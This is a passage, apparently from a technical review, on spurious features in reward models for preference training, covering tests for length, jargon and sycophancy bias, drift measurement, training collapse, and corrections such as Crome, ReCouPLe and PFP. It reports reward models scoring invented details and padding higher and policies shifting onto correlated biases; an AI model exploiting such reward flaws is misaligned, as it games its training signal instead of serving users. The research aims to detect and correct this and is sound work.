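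The first two steps need no preference labels, so during training a developer can run them on the policy's latest answer pairs and see which features still vary before paying anyone to compare the answers. In one dataset, with answers from 21 models, the pairs differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. In another, a single model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values, and the pairs differed more in content.

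Movva and colleagues train a separate autoencoder on each dataset, so the resulting feature lists do not match. To compare datasets, they chose a common set of features and had a model label 10,000 random pairs from each dataset for those features. A developer could compare rounds the same way, and occasionally rerun the discovery step to look for new features.

The regression also finds associations, not causes. In one dataset, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, apparently because sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. A reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability where it is relevant. The researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness, so a developer who wants to know whether accuracy is falling needs a separate test with known answers.

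Other methods find features in the reward model itself. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) finds sparse features inside it and sorts them by whether they go with or against human preferences. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) train a language model to write grading instructions, and reward it when a judge following them agrees with the reward model. They tested this on two reward models at OpenAI. For the reward model trained on a population similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, the instructions favored usable content such as code and lists "even if minor inaccuracies" were present. For the one trained on experts' preferences, the instructions gave more weight to accuracy and following instructions. The two groups had seen different prompts and answers, so taste may not explain the whole difference. The instructions for the first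 group reproduced about 76% of the reward model's choices.

When an automated search finds no features that matter, that is weak evidence that none exist. *UNMASK* (2026) rediscovered the effects of length and formatting in a preference benchmark without any hint to look for them. But on the benchmark's precise instruction-following section, none of its 95 candidate features held up, and the results do not show whether surface features were irrelevant there or the method could not express them. *From Weights to Words* (2026) uses language models to propose meaningful dimensions that automated discovery misses, which may fill some of these gaps.

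### Testing a reward model with matched pairs

Recorded preferences cannot separate the effects of features that nearly always occur together, such as warmth and length in the pasta example. The users who see a feature may also be unusual, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. For example, medical experts ask specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon, and may well prefer them. A reward model trained on their choices could then favour jargon for everyone.

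Comparing counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of the same answer that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature, avoids much of this. Bharadwaj and colleagues built such pairs for length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. A language model first rewrote an answer to add more of the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The test compares these two rewrites with each other and not with the original, because rewriting leaves traces of its own that would otherwise appear in only one of the two answers being compared.

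Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Let m_i be 1 if the reward model gives the higher score to the version of pair i with more of the feature, and h_i be 1 if most people prefer that version. The two measures are

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i, \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |m_i - h_i|$$

Skew is how often the model favours the feature, and miscalibration is how often its choice differs from the majority's. Across four reward models and three general-purpose models acting as judges, average skew was above 60% and miscalibration was 39.4%. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from people's more than half the time.

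The two measures can give different impressions. Reward models and people chose the sycophantic version at similar rates, yet miscalibration was about 41% because they often chose it in different pairs. For structure, miscalibration was only about 15%, but this is weak evidence that models and people agree on individual pairs, because the models favoured structured answers 89.5% of the time. If people did so equally often but for unrelated reasons, the two would still disagree in only about 19% of pairs.

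Annotators slightly preferred jargon in the training data, but its link with human preference was weaker in the matched pairs, where little else differed. Jargon had probably accompanied something else that people valued, and the reward models learned to reward the jargon. Averaged over all five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model.

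Reward models can also err in the opposite direction. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer and two correct ones, a concise version averaging 171 words and a padded version averaging 477. Length should not affect how often a correct answer beats the wrong one. In an older reward model, the padded version beat the wrong answer more often than the concise one did. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove length bias, penalised padding so heavily that they sometimes scored a wrong answer above a long correct one. All five scored blunt wrong answers above wrong answers that began by admitting uncertainty. Developers should therefore test for both too much and too little of a feature, especially after trying to correct a bias.

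The result can also depend on the type of prompt, so an average over all prompts can hide a strong preference. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, found that a leading open reward model was almost neutral towards lists on a broad mix of prompts (a gap of 0.02 points) but strongly favoured them in how-to guides (2.30 points).

Their method searches for features and tests them with matched pairs. A language model looks at high- and low-scoring answers, proposes features, and then refines the most promising ones, while three other models make the test rewrites. One search started from an answer with a typo and found that, for some topics, the reward model gave higher scores to text with triple spaces between words. Another search led the team to test adding invented details about events that had never happened. These details raised the score by 2.52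 points on average, although the model acting as judge preferred the invented version only 16% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 2.52 points means that people would choose the invented version 93% of the time.

A reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model, so some of its biases can come from that model rather than from the users or the comparisons. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found this by comparing how ten reward models scored single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Those built on Google's Gemma ranked words about relationships higher, while those built on Meta's Llama ranked words about achievement and freedom higher. The difference also appeared between reward models trained on identical data. If a reward model favours a feature that the preference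 data do not, training a second one from a different base model on the same comparisons can help show whether the bias came from the base model.

### Measuring drift in the policy

A developer can summarise how far the policy's feature mix has moved with the KL divergence between the new shares and the old ones:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_j p_j^{\mathrm{new}} \ln \frac{p_j^{\mathrm{new}}}{p_j^{\mathrm{old}}}$$

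With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The table works through a mix that moves from 50/30/20 to 80/15/5.

| Most prominent feature | Old share | New share | Contribution in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 50% | 80% | +0.376 |
| Detail | 30% | 15% | −0.104 |
| Caveats | 20% | 5% | −0.069 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.203 |

The total works reasonably well for detecting large shifts, but it barely changes when a rare feature disappears. Suppose justified refusals make up 2% of answers and then disappear, while the other features keep their relative shares. Each remaining share grows by a factor of 1/0.98, so the divergence is ln(1/0.98), or about 0.02 nats, a tenth of the figure in the table. Swapping the old and new shares in the formula would make the divergence infinite in this case, but also whenever a small sample happened to contain no refusals.

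The measured divergence can exceed 0.02 nats by chance alone. With 25 features and 200 new answers, it would average about 0.06 nats even if the policy had not changed and the developer knew the old shares exactly.

A developer therefore needs to report each feature's share separately, with a margin of error. Detecting changes in rare features also takes large samples. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1% at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 2,300 answers from each round. It also helps to record how often each feature appears at all, because the feature mix counts only the most prominent feature in each answer. For example, an answer may still contain a caveat even if warmth is now more prominent.

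### When ranking accuracy rises and the writing collapses

Developers often monitor preference training by held-out ranking accuracy, which is how often the model scores the better answer higher in comparisons it was not trained on. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, October 2026) shows that this accuracy can be nearly perfect for a model that can no longer write.

Llama-2-7B was trained to rank four responses to driving situations by how severe the consequences would be. It put the best response first on 99.5% of 600 unseen lists, but when it had to write a response, it repeated the meaningless fragment "textt" in almost every sample. Fourteen of the 17 base models tested collapsed in a similar way, onto a single token or the forms of one word.

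The training loss depends only on the gap between the scores of better and worse answers, so both scores can fall as long as the gap grows. The damage happened in the model's final hidden state, the list of numbers from which it computes the probability of each possible next token. Training shifted this state in nearly the same direction at every position, in both good and bad answers. In four collapsed runs, the shift lowered both scores by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the gap by at most 2.7. The shift also made one token more likely at every position. Once this boost exceeded the lead of the base model's top choice, the token could replace it as the most likely next token.

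Li and colleagues confirmed the cause by adding the shift to the base model, which then collapsed too. Random shifts of the same size did not cause collapse. Subtracting half of the shift's effect from the collapsed model cut the share of degenerate samples from 100% to 0%.

How far the shift goes depends largely on how big the gap must get before the loss stops widening it. This kind of loss has almost no effect once β times the gap reaches 5. On UltraFeedback, the method that collapsed averaged log-probabilities over the tokens of an answer and set β to 0.12, so the loss kept widening the gap until it reached 5/0.12, or about 42 nats per token. Standard DPO adds up the log-ratios over the whole answer, which averaged 182 tokens. With β at 0.1, its loss reaches the same point at 5/(0.1 × 182), or about 0.3 nats per token. DPO did not collapse even with three times the usual amount of training.

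The team then compared 17 Llama-2 runs on UltraFeedback. Two public reward models scored each run's answers to 300 unseen prompts against the base model's. The better a run ranked held-out answers, the less often its own answers beat the base model's, with a correlation of −0.78 under one reward model and −0.79 under the other. A developer who chose among these methods by ranking accuracy would therefore tend to choose a bad one. But the runs differed in their losses and settings, so the correlation does not show that any given DPO run gets worse as its accuracy rises.

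Counting repeated phrases would have missed some failures, because some runs with SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model, produced strings of unrelated words. The probability that the trained model left on the base model's ten most likely tokens was a better warning sign. It had a correlation of 0.74 with one judge's win rates and 0.87 with the other's. In seven of nine base models, the token that eventually took over was among the eight that the shift boosted most before the collapse, in some cases 1,200 steps earlier. Li and colleagues found this in finished runs, so nobody has yet shown that it can warn of a collapse during training. Reading a few dozen samples after every round would have revealed the worst cases.

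### Errors in model-written labels

Most of these methods rely on language models to name features, rewrite answers or decide whether a feature is present. The models' explanations often sound more accurate than they are. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-4o why a reward model had scored one answer above another, then tested whether adding the named feature to the losing answer raised its score and whether removing it from the winning answer lowered that answer's score. Only 35% to 38% of the explanations passed both tests. Training a model to pass them raised the figure to between 38% and 48%. Clumsy rewrites may have caused some of the failures, but an explanation that has not passed such a test is only a guess.

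Movva and colleagues check their feature names by having a second model judge which answer in each of 300 pairs has more of the named feature. They keep a name if these judgments correlate significantly with the feature's actual values. With 32 features to test, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough, so a name can pass while explaining only about 3% of the variation in those values. The researchers call the names a starting point and recommend reading examples with high and low values.

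A model that labels answers may also share the biases of the model it is checking, and *Debiasing Reward Models* warns that this could affect its own evaluation. When Bharadwaj and colleagues used general-purpose models to judge matched pairs of answers, the models chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. Asking such a model whether an answer contains flattery is probably safer than asking it which answer is better.

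Even a fairly accurate labeller can hide the loss of a feature. Suppose it recognises 90% of the answers that contain a caveat, but also sees one in 5% of those that don't. If the true share falls from 20% to 5%, the measured share falls from 22% to about 9%. If caveats vanish entirely, the labeller still reports 5%. When people have checked a random sample of the labels, the developer can estimate both error rates and correct for them:

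$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{measured share} - \text{false alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false alarm rate}}$$

For the measured 9.25%, this gives (0.0925 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 5%. The error rates can change as the policy's style changes, so people need to check a new sample from time to time. Changing the labelling model or prompt can also look like drift. The developer can rule this out by rescoring an old batch of answers with the new setup.

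## Teaching the reward model which features matter

Collecting more comparisons often fails to fix a reward model that gives too much weight to length or none to accuracy, because comparisons from the same source repeat the pattern that caused the error. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar explain why by treating preference learning as a problem of cause and effect.

### Why more of the same data does not help

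A reward model has to predict what users would choose if one property of an answer changed and everything else stayed the same. It can learn this from recorded choices only under certain conditions. One is overlap, meaning that the data contain every combination of the features that matter. If warm answers are always long, no number of comparisons can separate the effect of warmth from that of length. If warmth and length are imperfectly correlated, more data helps, but the developer may need many more comparisons. In a simple regression with two features whose correlation is r, a developer needs about 1/(1 − r²) times as many comparisons as with uncorrelated features, which is about five times as many at a correlation of 0.9 and fifty times as many at 0.99.

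Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on UltraFeedback by defining the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. They varied the correlation between the two features in training (it is 0.63 in the full dataset), then tested the reward models on answers where the correlation was negative. Accuracy was 64.5% when the features had been uncorrelated in training and 57.8% when their correlation had been 0.9. On new answers that resembled the training data, accuracy stayed between 67% and 70%, so an ordinary held-out test would not have revealed most of the drop.

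Another condition is that the people who judge one kind of answer have the same aims as those who judge another. Chatbot logs usually violate this condition because users both write the prompts and rate the answers. In the earlier example of medical experts who like jargon, we cannot learn from the logs what those experts would want from an answer to an everyday question.

To imitate this, the researchers simulated two groups of raters, one that cared about helpfulness and one that cared about harmlessness. When each group judged only the type of prompt that matched its aim, all three reward models were just under 55% accurate on mismatched cases, where chance is 50%. More data from the same source would not add any mismatched cases, but accuracy rose when the training data included some. A model with a separate output for each aim also did better than one that received the aim as an extra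 input. Both models need to know what each user was trying to achieve, which products rarely record.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend deliberately changing features and seeing how preferences respond. Most of the methods below do something similar by rewriting answers or asking users questions. The oldest corrections are simpler and only reduce the reward for length.

### Penalising length

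One approach is to change the data. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) balanced comparisons so that, for any given difference in length, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. This weakened the link between length and reward on one dataset while accuracy stayed above chance, but the length bias remained on another. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) combines balanced sampling with a penalty in the reward model's loss, on the assumption that each reward is the sum of a quality part and a length part.

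Another approach is to subtract a charge for length from the reward. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) does this for DPO, which has no separate reward model to correct. It subtracts α|y| from the reward in the standard objective, where |y| is the answer's length in tokens. The usual derivation then gives

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\right)$$

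Suppose α is 0.01 and the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one. The length terms add 1, so at the start of training the loss assigns the recorded choice a probability of 73% instead of 50%. Because length already explains much of the choice, the pair's influence on training falls from 0.5 to 0.27. If the preferred answer is instead 100 tokens shorter, the pair's influence rises to 0.73. The method therefore learns most from pairs where the shorter answer won.

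The first hundred extra words may raise a reward model's score more than the fifth hundred, so a fixed penalty per token, which assumes that the bias is linear, may correct it poorly. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a small extra model to learn how the bias varies with length, then corrects for it. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) instead adds a term to the reward model's training that penalizes scores that depend on length, and reports better results than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty.

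Fein and colleagues, who found that newer reward models penalise padding too heavily, correct the model's internal state. They average the final hidden state over verbose correct answers and subtract the average over concise correct ones. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction p that roughly represents verbosity. Whenever the reward model scores an answer, they remove that direction from its hidden state h:

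$$h_{\mathrm{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

This correction needs few examples and no retraining. On school maths problems, it shrank the gap in reward between concise and padded correct answers, whichever the model had favoured, without lowering accuracy. It also reduced the penalty for phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure". After the correction, the reward models preferred direct answers on questions they could judge correctly and hedged answers on questions they got wrong. The correction did little for sycophancy, which does not seem to correspond to a single direction.

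### What a length penalty can do to other features

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a leading open reward model, with and without a penalty for every hundred tokens. The penalty shortened answers as intended, but it also made the model express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its score on a multiple-choice test did not change. The penalty was responsible for these side effects, since confidence and accuracy stayed the same as before training when it was left out.

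This is probably because features are correlated, so a penalty on length also changes features that tend to accompany it, such as caveats. Lamparth and colleagues call this "reward bias substitution", because training pressure moves from the corrected feature to others correlated with it.

### Rewriting answers to separate content from length

Using a length penalty requires the developer to know how much length should affect the reward. Counterfactual training data can instead teach the reward model which response to score higher when the longer one has worse content.

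Bharadwaj and colleagues, whose matched pairs exposed several biases, also used rewriting to reduce them. They took existing comparisons and added a bias such as jargon to the rejected answer, leaving the preferred answer unchanged. Further training on these pairs and some ordinary ones reduced all five biases in the reward models, with the largest changes for jargon and vagueness. But the added feature is always in the rejected answer, so the new pairs include no examples where jargon is appropriate, as it might be for a doctor.

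Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, vary length and content separately. Suppose someone asks whether cooked rice can go in the freezer. Answer A takes 200 words and repeats itself. Answer B takes 60 words and adds how quickly to cool the rice. The reward model prefers A. The method then works as follows:

1. GPT-4o-mini writes several versions of A with the same content at other lengths, including A′, which is as short as B. It does the same for B.
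2. The reward model compares the new versions with the other original answer. If its preference reverses in more than half of these comparisons, the method concludes that length drove the original choice.
3. The training data then gain a pair in which B beats A′. They also gain pairs in which A beats A″, a version of A that is equally long but has worse content.

Of about 50,000 pairs, 47% showed length bias by this test, and they produced some 412,000 training pairs.

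The results are mixed. On Chatbot Arena votes in which people had preferred a much shorter answer, the original reward model agreed with them only 25% of the time. Retraining raised this to 49%, about what choosing at random would give. The retrained model no longer favoured length, but this result does not show that it could recognise the better answer. Its average on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, also stayed near chance. Yet the policy trained on it had a length-adjusted win rate of 37% against Llama-2-7B-chat, compared with 19% for the policy trained on the original reward model and 17% for the starting model. The reward model must have learned something from the rewrites that those benchmarks do not measure, perhaps to mark down vague or incomplete answers.

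The new labels also depend on A′ keeping the content of A. Because B and A′ are equally long, the method treats the reward model's preference for B over A′ as a judgement of content. If shortening A removed a detail that users valued, B may be better than A′ but not better than A.

### Crome: changing what matters and ignoring the rest

Both of these methods need a list of unwanted features. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces Crome, a method developed at Google DeepMind that starts from a list of wanted features instead. For each question, a language model lists the attributes that a good answer should have, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites existing answers to make them better or worse on one attribute at a time, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

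These pairs teach the reward model what to notice. To teach it what to ignore, Crome uses pairs that should tie. An obvious way to make them would be to restyle an answer and keep its content, but an earlier version of the paper (2025) explains that restyling can change the content by accident, and that paraphrases do not resemble the variety of style in real answers. Crome leaves both answers alone and changes the question. For example, it pairs two answers about the themes of a Renaissance comedy with a question about programming for serial ports. Neither answer is any use, so the reward model should score them equally, however much they differ in length or polish. If Δ is the difference between their scores, the loss for a tie is

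$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 points. Before training, Srivastava and colleagues drop the new pairs that an ordinary reward model already gets right with confidence.

With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, Crome scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary reward model and 82.5% for RRM, an earlier method that also uses answers from other questions. The most relevant test used 761 pairs in which the correct answer was at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one. Although Crome's training included no instruction to ignore length, it chose correctly 83% of the time, compared with 68% for RRM and 64% for the ordinary reward model.

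On a test that alters answers without changing their meaning, Crome beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of change but did 31 points worse when the change was to append code. On the newer RewardBench 2, Crome was better than the ordinary reward model at judging factuality and safety, but about two points worse on both maths and precise instruction-following. The tie pairs may partly explain these weaknesses, because they train the model to ignore style only when both answers are off-topic, and it may not do the same when answers are relevant.

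As a further check on these reward models, the table compares the policies trained on them by length-adjusted win rate and change in answer length. It includes ODIN, a 2024 method that trains separate scores for quality and length and uses only the quality score. The two studies used different base models and opponents, so the win rates are comparable only within each study.

| Study | Reward model | Length-adjusted win rate | Answer length compared with ordinary reward model |
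|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, Oh and Lee | Ordinary | 19.0% | – |
| | ODIN | 12.2% | −50% |
| | Counterfactual pairs | 37.2% | −45% |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Ordinary | 52.4% | – |
| | ODIN | 41.5% | −48% |
| | RRM | 56.2% | +6% |
| | Crome | 59.9% | −4% |

ODIN halved the length of answers in both studies and made them worse, even by a measure that adjusts for length. Crome's policy wrote answers almost as long as before, although its reward model was much better at preferring a short correct answer to a long wrong one. Much of that length may have been useful, or the policy may have learned kinds of padding that the test pairs did not cover.

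### Asking users which features mattered

Crome relies on a language model to identify what makes an answer good, but a developer can also ask the users. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person choosing mushrooms. A single choice shows that the person prefers mushroom A to mushroom B, but not why. If they add that they chose A for its colour and shape, they also imply that weight did not matter, because people who explain a choice usually mention what was important.

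The method uses this implication to create extra training comparisons. Suppose A is green, round and weighs 20 grams, while B is red, flat and weighs 50 grams. The method swaps the weights but keeps the preference for A, so the reward model also learns that a green, round, 50-gram mushroom beats a red, flat, 20-gram one. The study's mushrooms had six features. If a person mentions two of them and A and B differ on the other four, the swaps produce 15 extra comparisons from one explanation. Users also say which mushroom they prefer on each feature, and the training loss counts these answers and the overall choices equally.

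In simulations, this method needed fewer examples to learn the true reward than learning from choices alone, especially when only one or a few features mattered. It also worked with real written descriptions of flight preferences, which GPT-4 converted into lists of relevant features. In a study with 36 people, those who explained their choices did not report significantly more frustration than those who only chose, but with 12 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

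The participants, however, were following scoring rules the researchers had given them. They knew exactly which features counted, so the study could not show what happens when people forget to mention one.

### When an unmentioned feature still matters

Suppose a user compares two answers to a tax question. One is clear and correct, the other muddled and wrong. The user picks the first and explains that it was clearer. Swapping the unmentioned feature creates a pair in which a clear wrong answer beats a muddled correct one. If clarity is worth c points and accuracy a points, the loss on the two pairs together is

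$$-\log \sigma(c + a) - \log \sigma(c - a)$$

For any value of c, this is lowest when a is zero. Training on the original pair alone would have given accuracy some credit, and adding the swap removes all of it.

The user may have left out accuracy because they missed the error or took correctness for granted. In other cases, the difference is too small to mention. Someone who ignores a gap between 20 and 50 grams may care a great deal about a two-kilogram mushroom. Peng and colleagues partly allow for this. They treat an unmentioned feature as irrelevant only for the values in that comparison, and swap only those values. If both mushrooms weigh 20 grams, the method infers nothing about weight. But it can still wrongly treat a feature as irrelevant if the feature varied and the user didn't mention it.

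A developer can reduce the risk by never swapping accuracy or safety just because users didn't mention them. For other features, the developer can test the inference by showing some users the swapped pair and recording what they choose. Peng and colleagues point out that swapping is also harder for text than for mushrooms, because a feature such as toxicity can't be cleanly separated from the rest of an answer.

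### ReCouPLe: using a reason without discarding the rest

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, also ask for reasons, but they object that the mushroom method needs a fixed list of features. Their method, ReCouPLe, accepts a reason in ordinary words and reserves part of the reward for whatever the reason leaves out.

It was built for robots. In one task, a robot arm should pick up the larger of two cubes, but in the training data the larger cube is always red. A reward model can fit these data perfectly by rewarding red. ReCouPLe also receives the reason "the cube is larger", which a language model converts into a list of numbers ψ. The reward model represents each attempt by the robot as another list, φ, and ReCouPLe splits this into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

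$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

The part aligned with the stated reason and the remainder both contribute to the reward, but training requires the aligned part to predict the choice by itself. Suppose the stated reason is size, and picking up the large red cube scores 2 points more than picking up the small blue one, with 1 point from size and 1 from the remainder, which includes colour. A strict version of the method pushes the remainder's contribution to this difference to zero, so that only size separates the two scores. A looser version requires only that size contribute more than the remainder. Another term limits the stated reason's share of the total reward, so that the model still uses the remainder.

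The test swapped the colours, so that the smaller cube was red. After training on two tasks, an ordinary reward model chose correctly 60% of the time on the picking task. An adaptation of Peng and colleagues' method was correct 62% of the time, and the strict version of ReCouPLe was correct 82% of the time. With 2,000 comparisons per task instead of 1,000, ReCouPLe's accuracy rose to 91% while the other two barely improved, as expected from the causal argument. ReCouPLe still reached 78% with reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, so a developer would not need to ask every user for reasons.

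The strict version did best with the cubes because only size mattered there. In another set of robot tasks, where attempts differed in many ways, the looser version trained slightly better policies. Chatbot answers are more like the second case. A user who prefers one answer to another because it is clearer usually also cares whether it is true, but the strict version would train the model to treat the two answers as equally true.

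All of the tests were simulated, and a program generated the reasons from the true reward. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be unreliable or expensive to collect. A user who did not notice an error will not give it as a reason under any method.

### Who decides that a feature is spurious?

Each of these methods depends on a judgement about which features of an answer should affect its reward. Kim, Oh and Lee decided that length should not. Crome uses a language model to choose the features, and in one of the paper's examples the model listed conciseness among the qualities of a good answer about global warming. The reward model then learned to prefer a more concise answer to that question, whether or not people asking it wanted one.

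Lamparth and colleagues define a feature as spurious if the true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the other features are known. But nobody observes the true reward, and preference data alone cannot show which features are spurious, because the same votes fit several explanations, as in the pasta example. Whether a feature counts as spurious can also change with the set of answers and the people who label them.

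There is still a good case for correcting for length and similar features. People who choose quickly may take length as a sign of effort without reading to the end, and verbosity was the most common complaint about the disliked answers that Hong and colleagues studied. Reward models also overvalue these features. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' matched pairs, people on average slightly disliked the features that the reward models favoured, so bringing a model back into line with its users doesn't remove anything they want.

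The objection to this correction is that many users want what it removes. A student may need every step of a proof, and someone frightened by a test result may need a warm answer more than a brief one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, which matters more in a summary than in creative writing, so a single penalty cannot suit both. ODIN's results suggest that reducing length can also reduce quality.

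Averages can hide this conflict. Suppose half of a product's users are students and half are engineers, and 70% of the students but only 30% of the engineers prefer the longer of two otherwise similar answers. Overall, people choose the longer answer half the time, so length looks spurious. If the developer removes length from the reward and the model picks a length at random, users in each group get the length they prefer half the time. A reward model that took the user or the task into account could raise that to 70% for both groups.

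Both sides have a point, and a developer can decide separately for each feature. Almost no users want triple spaces or invented details, so it is safe to remove any reward for them. For length and warmth, it is better to show users pairs of responses that differ only in that feature, separately for each main type of task, and correct the reward model only where it overstates their preference. If people prefer the longer version 55% of the time and the reward model predicts 80%, the reward gap should fall from 1.39 to 0.20, not to zero, because users do slightly prefer the longer version.

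The developer then has to check that the correction worked, and Lamparth and colleagues show that the usual checks are inadequate. They prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that overcorrected or moved the bias elsewhere, even if the developer knows the true reward of every answer in the set. The difference appears only in the answers of a policy that has adapted to the corrected reward. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to show that it had worked. They recommend optimising at least two different starting models against the corrected reward, either by training or by picking the highest-scoring of many candidate answers, and reporting how the answers change in length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness.

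## Keeping the mix of features steady across rounds

Even with an accurate reward model, a policy can become narrow, because each round can multiply the odds of whatever users slightly prefer. Kim and colleagues therefore control the mix of features directly, using a method called Preference Feature Preservation (PFP). They sort preference features into five groups of five and estimate how often each feature decided the choices in an initial dataset. In every later round, they prompt the model for those features in the same proportions.

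Suppose conciseness decided 30% of the initial choices about style. Under PFP, about 30% of new prompts then include an instruction to be concise, and the policy follows it in both answers. Choosing between them can teach the model which concise answer is better, but gives little evidence about whether concise answers are better than vivid ones. The gap Δ for conciseness in the odds formula is therefore close to zero, so the preference for conciseness can compound only slightly across rounds.

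### From comparisons to a target mix

PFP uses a fixed list of features:

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Style | Clarity, conciseness, format, vividness, consistency |
| Tone | Formal, authoritative, sophisticated, engaging, familiar |
| Harmlessness | Sensitivity, safety, accuracy, morality, trustworthiness |
| User's background knowledge | Basic, novice, intermediate, advanced, expert |
| Informativeness | Relevance, practicality, depth, creativity, efficiency |

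The method starts with seed data of 10,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback. For each comparison, GPT-4o is given the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one, and picks one feature from each group as the most likely reason for the choice. For background knowledge, it infers how much the person must already know to prefer that answer. Each comparison gets five labels, such as format, formal, accuracy, basic and depth, and the share of each label within its group becomes the target.

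A new prompt has no recorded choice to explain, so PFP has to predict its labels from the prompt alone. Kim and colleagues trained five small classifiers to do this, one per group. Their accuracy on 917 held-out examples ranged from 50% to 69%, compared with 20% for random guessing among five options. The 69% was for informativeness, and was only slightly better than always answering "depth", which would be right about 65% of the time.

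The classifiers also predicted common features too often. They assigned depth to 82% of prompts, so using their predictions directly would have changed the mix that PFP is meant to preserve.

### Forcing the average to match

To correct this, PFP adjusts the predicted probabilities until their average over all new prompts matches the target, while changing them as little as possible. If q(x)_j is the classifier's probability of feature j for prompt x, the adjusted probability is

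$$\tilde q(x)_j = u(x)\, q(x)_j\, v_j$$

The weight v_j is the same for every prompt and makes feature j more or less common overall. The factor u(x) rescales each prompt's probabilities so they add up to one. *Sinkhorn Distances* (2013) draws on a 1967 theorem by Sinkhorn and Knopp, which implies that only one table of this form has the required row and column totals. Their algorithm finds it by correcting the columns, then the rows, and repeating.

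For example, the classifier might predict 90% clarity and 10% vividness for one prompt, and 70% and 30% for another, when the target average is 50/50. Clarity averages 80%, so the algorithm multiplies the clarity probabilities by 0.5/0.8 and the vividness probabilities by 0.5/0.2. It then rescales each prompt's probabilities to sum to 100%, which gives 69/31 and 37/63. The average is now 53/47, so the algorithm repeats both steps until the probabilities settle at about 66/34 and 34/66.

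The first prompt is still more likely than the second to get clarity. But the classifier also predicted clarity for the second prompt, and the adjustment changed that prediction. If the original prediction was correct, matching the overall mix has made the assignment worse.

In the experiments, the adjustment removed most of the classifiers' distortion but overcorrected slightly. For each group, the table shows the feature whose share the classifiers distorted most.

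| Feature | Share in seed data | Classifier's share | Share after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 36.2% | 44.5% | 34.7% |
| Formal | 38.8% | 43.2% | 36.8% |
| Accuracy | 37.6% | 44.5% | 36.2% |
| Novice | 10.7% | 7.2% | 12.1% |
| Depth | 65.5% | 82.0% | 61.4% |

### From features to training pairs

PFP next uses the adjusted probabilities to draw one feature from each group for each prompt. GPT-4o turns the five features into a system prompt, a paragraph of instructions that comes before the user's message. For example, the system prompt for "format", "formal", "accuracy", "basic" and "depth" describes a formal and precise expert who gives detailed, well-structured answers to someone with basic knowledge.

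Two answers written under the same system prompt tend to be so alike that it is hard to say which is better. GPT-4o therefore writes two system prompts from the same five features, and the policy writes one answer under each. One of the two prompts is then picked at random as the context for scoring, and the answer with the higher score implied by the policy itself is the winner. DPO trains the policy on the result, and the new policy becomes the reference model for the next round.

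Kim and colleagues also lower the sampling temperature, which controls how random GPT-4o's wording is, from 1.25 in the first round to 0.5 in the fourth. The two system prompts become more alike, and the researchers expect the answers to as well. They want to start with easy comparisons and move on to harder ones.

### What the experiments found

The main experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the seed data, then on four rounds of 5,000 prompts each. It compared PFP with iterative DPO, which used an external reward model, and with SPA, which, like PFP, uses the policy's own implied scores. The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares the model's answers with GPT-4's own. GPT-4 also scores the model's MT-Bench answers out of 10.

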